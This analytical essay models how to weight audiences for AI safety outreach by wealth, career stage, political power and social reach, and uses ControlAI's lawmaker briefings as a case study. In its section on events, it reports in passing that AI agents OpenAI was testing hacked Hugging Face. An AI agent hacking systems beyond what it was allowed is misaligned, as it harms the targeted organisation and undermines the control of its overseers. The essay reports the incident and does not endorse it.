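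A few people give much of the money for AI safety, but an introductory video would hardly change what Moskovitz gives. A donor weight should therefore be highest for rich people who don't yet give to AI safety. An audience's total wealth doesn't show how many such people it includes.

### Whether money is scarce

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field had more money than it could spend well. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

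Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) likewise named staff time as the main limit on the organization's impact and reported that it had more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reported that other major funders also have too few staff.

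These sources aren't very independent. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that groups Coefficient likes can still be short of money for several reasons. Some are waiting for it to review them, and some want to depend on it less, so they need money from other donors, which is scarcer.

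Small projects also struggle to get funded. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a round run by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative with $1 million to give. Reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed ones got nothing. Fairly small donors can matter at this scale. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that individual donors covered $100,000 of a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, which was testing whether AI models manipulate people.

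The value of a donation therefore depends on whose money it is. In an appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving claimed that the gifts it recommends to them are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar of AI safety funding from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Coefficient has an interest in saying so, but outside donors can plausibly fund things Good Ventures can't. In the podcast example, if a founder's dollar is worth 3 ordinary dollars because she funds groups that need independence from Coefficient, the audience weight rises from 3.5 to 8.5. If she gives to a large funder that is already short of staff, her dollar might be worth only 0.2 ordinary dollars, and the weight falls to 1.5.

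Any weight set this way may soon be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the offering price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

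Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could produce about $37 billion a year in donations to all causes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has put the figure at around $40 billion, but TNW pointed out that this comes from essentially the same model. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, that would equal everything the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026. Finding another donor would then be worth much less, unless the field had also found many more people to spend the money.

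### What money misses

Money is a good measure of influence when the outreach aims to bring in donations. Evaluators can check their forecasts against what people later give, while forecasts of policy change are much harder to check.

Income is a poor measure of who decides how money is spent. If a grantmaker earns $180,000 (an invented salary), the income method gives her a weight of 15, but she might direct over 160 times her salary in her first year. According to Muehlhauser, people like her are scarcer than the money they hand out. Income also doesn't capture the student's future research or a legislator's vote.

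An evaluator should therefore count donations as only one of the actions she adds up. If she instead scales the whole sum by income, she gives the Miami developer twenty times as much credit as the student for research, even though he will never do any.

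## Setting weights by career stage and entry into the field

A student's future work on AI safety may be worth far more than anything she could donate. An evaluator who wants to bring people into the field can estimate what a minute of outreach adds by multiplying three numbers:

Expected years of work × increase in the chance of entering the field × value of a year's work

The years and their value make up the viewer's influence, and the increase in her chance of entering is her responsiveness.

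Suppose a minute of video raises a 21-year-old computer science student's chance of entering the field by 0.002 percentage points. If she enters, she will stay for 20 years, and each year is worth 1 unit. A 45-year-old engineer with a mortgage is a tenth as responsive and would stay for 10 years, but her experience makes each year worth 1.5 units. The student's minute is then worth 0.0004 units and the engineer's 0.00003, so the student counts about 13 times as much. (All these numbers are invented.)

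The student's youth accounts for only a factor of two, because her remaining career is longer. Most of the gap comes from assuming that she is still deciding what to do. If she has already accepted a job at a bank and the engineer has just been laid off, the engineer may well be more responsive. An evaluator should therefore look for people about to make a career decision, whatever their age.

Even the factor of two may be too high, because people leave fields. If 10% of researchers leave AI safety each year, someone with 40 working years ahead can expect to spend about 9.9 of them in the field, only 12% more than the 8.8 expected for someone with 20 years ahead.

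Some evidence suggests that people early in their careers are more receptive. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* broke down a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and found that those with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). But moving into a field is much harder than sympathising with it.

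### The survey about Robert Miles

Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's audience a weight of 12, twice Cognitive Revolution's and three times Rational Animations'. That weight rests heavily on three people who credited Miles's videos with their careers and on Abramovitch's informal survey of about 50 people, all of whom named Miles first. Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context were the next most popular answers. He met about 46 of the 50 over three days at Mox or Taco Tuesday in San Francisco and messaged the other four, who work in AI safety.

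Trazzi's simpler explanation for the first mentions was that Miles had been practically the only "AI safety YouTuber" for about eight years. Miles also shows his face, unlike the people behind most of the channels Abramovitch rated. People would think of him first even if his videos had never changed anyone's career.

The reversed inference that Trazzi suspected can even put two channels in the wrong order, as in this invented example of a field with 2,000 researchers:

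| | Famous channel | Obscure channel |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Researchers who watch it | 1,800 | 100 |
| Researchers who entered because of it | 60 | 6 |
| Entrants per 100,000 viewers | 6 | 12 |

Nearly every researcher watches the famous channel, but most found it after they were already interested in the field. Far fewer watch the obscure one, but its viewers are twice as likely to enter the field because of it. If both audiences watch for equally long, the obscure channel should get twice the weight for careers, even though a survey would find 18 times as many researchers watching the famous one.

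The three people who credited Miles with their careers are better evidence than the 50 first mentions because they at least described an effect. But the survey couldn't count people who watched the same videos and went on to do something else.

Abramovitch conceded that his choice of respondents led to an "SF/AI safety bias". He still defended the weight on Miles's audience, because much of that audience comes from Computerphile and consists largely of young people who enjoy academic problems in their spare time. He thought the weight should, if anything, be much higher. His argument rightly starts from the viewers, but he gave no figures to support it.

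He may be right, because his reference audience is people drawn at random from the world's population, and almost none of them have the training to do AI safety research. If one in 10,000 of Miles's viewers enters the field because of him, and one in 10 million random people would after watching the same videos (these figures are also invented), the weight for careers alone is 1,000. But funders choose between channels, and the survey gives little reason to think that Miles's viewers are worth three times as much as those of Rational Animations.

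An older survey offers slightly better evidence about Miles's viewers. In 2021 the nonprofit AI Safety Support asked people interested in AI safety what was keeping them from working on it and what would help. A former staff member, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from Miles's audience. One question drew 120 answers, so perhaps 60 or more of his viewers were interested enough to fill in a form. That doesn't show that his videos made them interested or that any of them later got a job. The staff member also recalled that many respondents asked for help they didn't know already existed. So outreach to people who are already convinced could still be useful if it tells them what help is available.

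### How people enter the field

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a much larger group, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a member of its grantmaking staff, reports the results. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the effective altruism movement's conferences with 12%. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, got 11%.

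No YouTube channel appears in the published table, which includes entries with as few as five mentions. This makes it less likely that Miles is a leading route into the field. The difference between university groups and YouTube is probably even larger per person reached than the percentages alone show, since the groups must reach far fewer people. The difference is smaller per minute, because group members spend many hours together.

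Some of these people may still have started with a video. Someone who watched one at 16 and joined a university group at 19 might list only the group. Video has also grown a lot since 2023. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of its videos. But it cut spending on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact, presumably because they brought in too few of the right people for the money.

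According to the same review, the 2024 EA Survey showed that 80,000 Hours remained a major influence on how people got involved in effective altruism. This is weaker evidence about AI safety, because the movement also includes people who work on global health and animal welfare.

All these surveys have the same problem as Abramovitch's, because they reached people who had already entered the field or come close. They also make it hard to divide credit among the influences on a person's career. In one career history from *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone handed Marius Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning, began AI safety research with a grant in 2022, joined the research fellowship MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would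 not exist without MATS, and it might not exist without the book either. Both could be true, but a funder who gives each full credit for Apollo will count it twice.

To find out whether an influence was necessary, an evaluator needs to know what similar people did without it. The training programmes could collect this evidence fairly easily, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, found none that had published a comparison group. Only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

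A comparison matters because part of MATS's apparent effect could come from picking applicants who would have succeeded anyway. MATS is more open than most, and in its alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated may well have found another way into the field.

The audit suggested comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Their scores are nearly equal, so later differences in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. A video has no admissions cutoff, and watching one minute of it must have a much smaller effect than a fellowship lasting months. Any estimate of how much that minute raises a student's chance of entering the field is therefore still a guess.

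### What one more entrant adds

The value of a year's work depends on whether someone else would have done the job, and how well. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. If a video attracts a strong applicant who gets a place, somebody else misses out, because the number of places stays the same. If the new fellow's work is worth 1.1 units a year and the other person's would have been worth 1 (invented values), the field gains 0.1 units a year.

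How much weight to give career stage depends on which people the field lacks. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS heard that organisations can't take on more junior researchers because they have too few senior ones to supervise them, and that AI automation is raising the standard newcomers must meet.

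These shortages could reverse the comparison between the student and the engineer. Suppose the student's work adds only 0.1 units a year, because she takes a place that someone nearly as good would have filled. The engineer's work adds 10 units a year, because her experience managing research teams lets an organisation hire and train juniors. With everything else unchanged, the engineer's minute is now worth 0.0002 units and the student's 0.00004, so the engineer counts five times as much even though she is still a tenth as responsive.

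Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected in the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months. This is a benefit, but it should be counted as time saved. If a video gets someone into the field a year earlier than she would have joined anyway, it has added about one year of work rather than 20.

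Some entrants create jobs instead of filling them, as Hobbhahn did. A few such people could make up much of an audience's value, but they are hard to recognise in advance. In three earlier MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The audit also describes a senior researcher who looked back at his early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that he had rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

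These people were all already interested or able enough to apply or get noticed, which makes it harder to predict who among them will do best. An evaluator can still give computer science students a higher weight than retired accountants, but she has much less reason to favor MIT students over those at a good state university.

An entrant's work can also have negative value. In a 2024 report, MATS listed three alumni who described their work as being on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. People disagree about whether such jobs are a loss. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for AI companies and called that "a plus not a minus". Others think safety-minded staff do some good at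 these companies. If one entrant in ten does as much harm as each of the others does good, the average value is a fifth lower than if all ten did good.

### Scoring career outcomes

Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by scoring what people do after the outreach. 80,000 Hours used to rate changes in people's career plans. It sent one of its user surveys to people whose changes it had rated from 1 to 10, and to "potential 10s" it had so far rated 0 or 0.1.

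If an evaluator adds up such scores, one change rated 10 counts for as much as a hundred rated 0.1. That makes sense if a few careers matter far more than the rest, but it also makes the total depend on a handful of judgements. Moving one "potential 10" from 0.1 to 10 would add as much to the total as finding 99 more people rated 0.1.

The summary of the latest 80,000 Hours review reports hours of engagement and doesn't mention rated plan changes. A reader used the review's figures to calculate that an hour of engagement cost $14.90 in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. Hours are much easier to count than plan changes, but they have the same problem as viewer-minutes, since nobody knows how many hours it takes to change one person's career.

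Changing a plan is also only the first step, because people drop out or go back to their old jobs. A stricter measure would count years of research and multiply each by its quality relative to a typical researcher's. If one viewer does five years of research that is twice as good as typical and another does a single year that is half as good, the total is 10.5 quality-adjusted research years. An evaluator could use this total to compare a video with a fellowship, but she would also have to estimate what the two viewers would have done otherwise and wait at least five years for the result.

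### Whether the student will be ready in time

The same delay affects the audience weight. A student may need years of training before she can do anything useful, and by then the important decisions about AI may already have been made. Someone in government could act much sooner, though how much power they have over policy is a separate question.

Suppose a student will have an influence of 10 in six years, while an official will have an influence of 3 in one year. Both are equally responsive. Each year there is some chance that the decisive period closes, after which neither can change anything. To get each person's expected influence, the evaluator multiplies her influence by the chance that the period is still open when she is ready:

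Expected influence = influence × (1 − yearly chance of closing)^(years until ready)

| Chance of closing each year | Student | Official |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 21% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.1 |

At 5% the student counts for two and a half times as much as the official, and at 30% for little more than half as much. The order flips at about 21%. (The influences, delays and chances are all invented.)

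Forecasts usually give the date by which something is as likely as not to have happened, which makes them hard to compare with a yearly chance. At 21% a year, the period is as likely as not to close within about 2.9 years. The official therefore counts for more only if the evaluator thinks the period will probably end in less than three years.

Some people in the field expect something like this. Kidd wrote in his defence of MATS that "we only have a few years, on median" before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If "a few" means three and the decisive period ends when AGI arrives, the student and the official score almost the same, 2.5 and 2.4. Other forecasters expect AGI to take decades. If the period has an even chance of closing within 20 years, the student scores 8.1 and the official 2.9. AGI's arrival is also only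 a rough guide to when the period closes, because governments might settle the important rules earlier, or people might still be able to change course for years afterwards.

An evaluator who isn't sure which forecasters to believe should average the scores under each forecast, not the yearly chances of AGI. Suppose she thinks 5% and 45% are equally likely to be right. If she averages them to 25%, the student scores 1.8 and the official 2.3. If she averages the scores under each forecast instead, the student gets 3.8 and the official still gets 2.3. The student comes out ahead because her high score if AGI arrives late more than makes up for her very low score if it arrives soon. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can therefore be a reason to keep some weight on students.

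The result also depends on the six-year delay. Hobbhahn took about seven years to get from his first book on the subject to his first research. A final-year student who can already program well might need only three years, in which case the official would count for more only if the yearly chance of closing were above about 45%. So a channel that attracts final-year students could deserve a much higher weight than one that attracts equally talented 15-year-olds.

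## Setting weights by political power

A funder who expects the decisive period to be short will care most about people who can already change the law. Outreach can get to them by two routes. Advocates can persuade lawmakers and officials directly, or they can persuade voters, who then press their lawmakers to act. The value of a minute on each route is:

Lawmaker's minute = increase in the chance that she supports a law × value of her support

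Voter's minute = increase in the chance that he presses his lawmaker × increase in the chance that she then supports the law × value of her support

When the evaluator compares the voter with the lawmaker, the value of the lawmaker's support cancels out, so the comparison depends on how much lawmakers respond to voters. If they don't respond at all, the voter's minute is worth nothing for policy until the next election, when he can help replace them.

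### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, the nonprofit that pays YouTube creators, also briefs lawmakers. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who heads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, reported more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, including 126 with parliamentarians themselves.

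ControlAI asked each of them to support a short statement that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the most powerful AI systems should be subject to binding regulation. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 parliamentarians had signed. These figures come from an evaluation by the forum writer lgonza and a co-author, who also reported that about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't yet supporters signed after a meeting.

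That is a high rate for a statement that mentions extinction. The first staffers and MPs to see ControlAI's text predicted that nobody would sign it, so the briefings probably changed some minds. But the rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they may have been more open to the message than those who didn't.

A rate of 48.5% across 160 meetings gives about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 must have come another way. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only 5 to 10 signatures. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues, which may explain many of the remaining signatures.

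These figures allow a rough comparison of lawmakers' and voters' attention. If a briefing lasts 30 minutes (an invented length), one signature takes about 62 minutes of lawmakers' attention. Through voters, a signature takes 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The Siliconversations video got one email for every 40 views, so a signature would take 40,000 to 80,000 views at that rate. If each viewer watches for five minutes (also invented), that is 200,000 to 400,000 minutes. On these assumptions, a minute of a lawmaker's attention is worth about 3,200 to 6,500 minutes of voters' attention.

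This is far above the range of 0.1 to 100 that Abramovitch considers normal for Qa, but he had video audiences in mind, which contain very few lawmakers. The ratio could be higher, because most videos lead to fewer emails and not every viewer is British. It could also be lower. García Martínez thinks the emails made MPs take the problem more seriously, so voters deserve some credit for signatures that followed a meeting.

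Lawmakers' attention is also much more expensive, so a weight in the thousands doesn't automatically make briefings better value. The evaluation gives staff numbers instead of costs. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees worked on the UK's legislatures. If each cost $120,000 a year (an invented figure), sixteen months of their work cost $480,000, or $3,840 per signature. At Mox's figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, the voters' route costs about $1,700 to $3,300 per signature. The two routes therefore cost about the same under assumptions that favor the video. If one view in 400 led to an email, which may be closer to typical, the voters' route would cost ten times as much.

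*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) estimates that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a "concrete chance" of achieving an international ban within a few years. That figure is a fundraising target, so it can't be used to calculate the cost per signature so far.

### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for recruitment speed, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. They aren't independent judges. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclosed all this and published their figures, so readers can check the conclusion.

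It depends heavily on whom one counts. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. That makes about 46 MPs. Counting only MPs changes the comparison:

| Campaign | MPs | Duration | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | about 3 |
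| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 | about 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 months | 87 | about 3–5 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | about 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI ties with Zero Hour, which had fewer staff working on Parliament, and is much slower than the other two. ControlAI's rate falls by roughly another fifth if the count starts in September 2024, when García Martínez began asking for signatures, rather than in December, as lgonza's does.

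ControlAI did have a harder task. When it launched, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, counted signatures on an early day motion, and signing one is a small commitment for an MP. The figures suggest that private briefings can win support for an unfamiliar cause at a respectable speed, even when the campaign starts with no contacts in Parliament, but they don't show that this is unusually fast.

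### From a signature to a law

A signature matters only if it makes a law or treaty more likely. ControlAI's supporters have raised the subject in Parliament, and the House of Lords held two debates on it in January 2026. In one, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer mentioned a lifelong interest in the subject and said they had first spoken about it as a hereditary peer in their twenties, so their conviction is unlikely to have come from ControlAI. The government responded by pointing to its existing work, including up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

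In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons debated it on 16 June, along with many other proposed clauses. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

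Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister to back it. The government would not, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government left room for narrower measures on national security.

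After about two years, Parliament has debated the subject several times but passed no legislation on it. It may be too early to expect more. The Big Ask campaign began in May 2005, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years later, in November 2008.

An evaluator who gives every parliamentarian the same weight will miss most of what happened here. Sobel tabled the amendment, introduced the bill, and chairs the human rights committee that has called for new AI legislation, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Most of the other signatories did much less. Members of the Scottish Parliament can't vote on a Westminster bill, and peers have no constituents to press them.

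Ministers matter more than any of these people, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. They are also the group ControlAI has reached least. Its evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Suppose a minister's support raises the chance of a law by 5 percentage points and a backbencher's by 0.02 points. Even if the minister is 20 times harder to persuade, her minute is worth 12.5 times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

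In the United States, a lawmaker's weight depends on how many other lawmakers already agree with her. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, when the new Congress meets.

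In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts 56 Democrats in the 100-seat Senate after the November midterms. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Wiblin doubts that any law strict enough to be useful could get that many votes.

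If he is right, a senator who would be the 50th to support a strict law adds little by herself, and so does one who would never support it. The most valuable senators are those who might provide the 61st to 67th votes, and even they add much only if the others can be won over too. A committee chair is a safer target because she can hold hearings and make company staff testify under oath, and the president can't veto that.

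ControlAI's reach in Congress also differs from its reach in Britain. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee, it briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. Staff advise members and draft their bills, so they deserve substantial weight, but an evaluator shouldn't give a meeting with an aide as much weight as one with a senator.

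### Whose opinions move policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tested how much average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups influence US policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side the main interest groups took. A regression estimating the effect of each group's views while holding the others constant gave coefficients of 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens.

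The estimates of 0.76 for affluent voters and 0.03 for average ones don't justify an audience weight that counts one affluent voter as 25 average ones. The 0.03 is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the ratio enormously. The two groups also mostly wanted the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, ran the method on simulated data and found that it tends to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes.

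Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) analyzed the same data more simply in *When Do the Rich Win?*. Majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Dividing those figures gives a weight of about 1.1 instead of 25. This ratio doesn't measure influence either, since most of these disagreements were small and a group can win because someone else wanted the same outcome.

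Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that the rich and the middle class tend to rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. A government that followed only the rich would therefore still do much of what the middle class wanted. This is reassuring about whether people get the policies they like, but an evaluator needs to know whether changing a voter's mind changes policy. If the middle class gets what it wants only because the rich want it too, changing middle-class minds won't change policy.

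None of this research justifies a large weight for billionaires or the founders of AI companies, because the affluent in these data are households at the 90th percentile, a group that includes many dentists and senior engineers. The coefficient for interest groups may be more relevant, because it is some evidence that voters have more influence when they act through an organisation.

Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, reviewed earlier studies and was more optimistic about ordinary voters' influence. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had tested for an effect, and the effect was stronger on issues that people cared about and paid attention to. He warned that researchers tend to study these issues, so the average effect across all issues is probably lower.

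AI rules seem to have broad public support but low salience. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In another poll, 67% think AI is advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. These questions are broad, and people can agree with them without supporting a ban on superintelligence. But the results leave few people to persuade that AI needs rules. Wiblin guesses that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash in the midterms. If so, many voters who want rules aren't choosing candidates on that basis.

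A video therefore adds very little if it only convinces an already worried voter that AI is dangerous, and more if it gets her to ask a candidate about the danger.

### Experiments on informing politicians

Most of this evidence is correlational, but a few researchers have randomly chosen which politicians to inform, which gives much better evidence about cause and effect.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes an experiment in New Mexico during a 2008 special session, when the governor had proposed a tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people across the state's 70 House districts, then sent half of the representatives the results for their own district. These representatives were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

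So legislators respond to voters, but they often don't know what voters think. This supports trying to influence legislators through voters. If most people in a district already want AI rules, a cheap addition would be to send their representative a credible local poll, which might do more than persuading another thousand voters. The effect would probably be smaller in Congress, because its members have more ways of finding out what their voters want than New Mexico's legislators, who are unpaid and have few staff.

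In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen mayors in Brazil about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. In a separate experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of such studies, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results.

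This is unusually direct evidence that information alone can change what a government does. But the policy was extremely easy to adopt, because it was cheap, raised money, had no organised opponents and was within the mayor's own power. A ban on superintelligence has none of these advantages. García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do about the problem.

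An evaluator who starts from 10 percentage points for an easy policy should assume much less for a contested one. A figure closer to the Brazilian result would be reasonable for small requests, such as asking a minister a question or holding a hearing. This fits ControlAI's experience in Canada, where one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

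### Experts or a mass movement

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to involve the public at all. Some would rather leave the issue to experts and officials. They fear that a public campaign will split voters for and against AI safety, probably along party lines, and that half of the legislature will then stop listening. They also expect a message to get simpler and less accurate as it spreads to millions of people. And they point out that governments deal with some remote dangers, such as asteroids, without popular demand.

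Polarisation can do damage even when it raises total support. In a hypothetical Senate, 33 of one party's 55 members and 27 of the other's 45 support an AI law, 60 in all. A loud campaign wins over 20 more in the first party and loses 17 in the second. Support rises to 63, but only 10 of those supporters are from the second party. Even if the whole first party then supported the law, it would have 65 votes, two short of the 67 needed to override a veto. An evaluator who thinks a video would have this effect should give its viewers a negative weight for policy, however much they liked it.

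Others answer that officials have known about the risk for years but have done little because they lack the political will. Regulation would cost powerful companies a lot of money, and politicians rarely take on such companies unless voters demand it. On this view, asteroids are a poor comparison because nobody makes money from them.

The comparison of British campaigns gives this side some support, although its authors used it to argue for briefings. Of the eight other campaigns, the Big Ask got the law it wanted, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum on EU membership. Both relied on public pressure, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. But signing up many supporters isn't enough on its own, as Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters and sent candidates only 10,315 emails. The campaigns compared are also well known and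 were picked partly because they had done relatively well, and many others must have mobilised the public and failed.

So far, the fear of polarisation hasn't come true in the US. Democratic and Republican voters feel roughly the same about AI, and Wiblin names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, among those pushing for action. This could change quickly, because the president opposes binding rules and many of his voters may follow him.

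Advocates' silence is also unlikely to keep AI out of elections. The industry's two biggest political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June and had raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). A former Trump aide announced another $100 million to promote the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). An advocate who talks only to experts would leave these groups to explain AI to voters.

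ControlAI both briefs lawmakers and helps constituents write to them. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the US had used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages. The two routes probably strengthen each other, since a briefed MP knows what a constituent's email is about, and an MP who gets many such emails has a reason to accept a briefing. This is a problem for fixed weights, because a minute of a voter's time may be worth very little if her representative has never heard of superintelligence, and much more after the representative has been briefed.

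Events may matter more than either route. Wiblin thinks two events did most to build support in Congress. AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Wiblin expects that only another incident at least as shocking would change the president's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him, and that the public would then be much more involved.

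An AI incident would raise the weight on voters just when lawmakers were deciding what to do. Lawmakers would have little time to learn the subject by then, so briefings and well-developed draft laws are worth more beforehand. A video for voters could wait until after the incident, since one they watch today would earn the higher weight only if they still remembered it.

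## Setting weights by reach to other people

A viewer with no legislative vote, no fortune and no plans to do research may still matter because other people listen to her. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld built a theory of public opinion on this idea in 1955. They argued that influence often flows in two steps, from the media to a minority of "opinion leaders" and from them to the people around them. The usual view at the time was that mass media act on each person directly. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) stress that opinion leaders are well-informed or sociable people whose friends and colleagues take their views seriously, rather than celebrities or officials. Older studies counted anyone who directly influences more than three or four others as an opinion leader, and some market researchers put the number as high as 14.

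This two-step flow suggests a simple estimate of what a viewer's reach adds:

Value of reach = people she could tell × chance that she tells each one × effect on each, compared with watching

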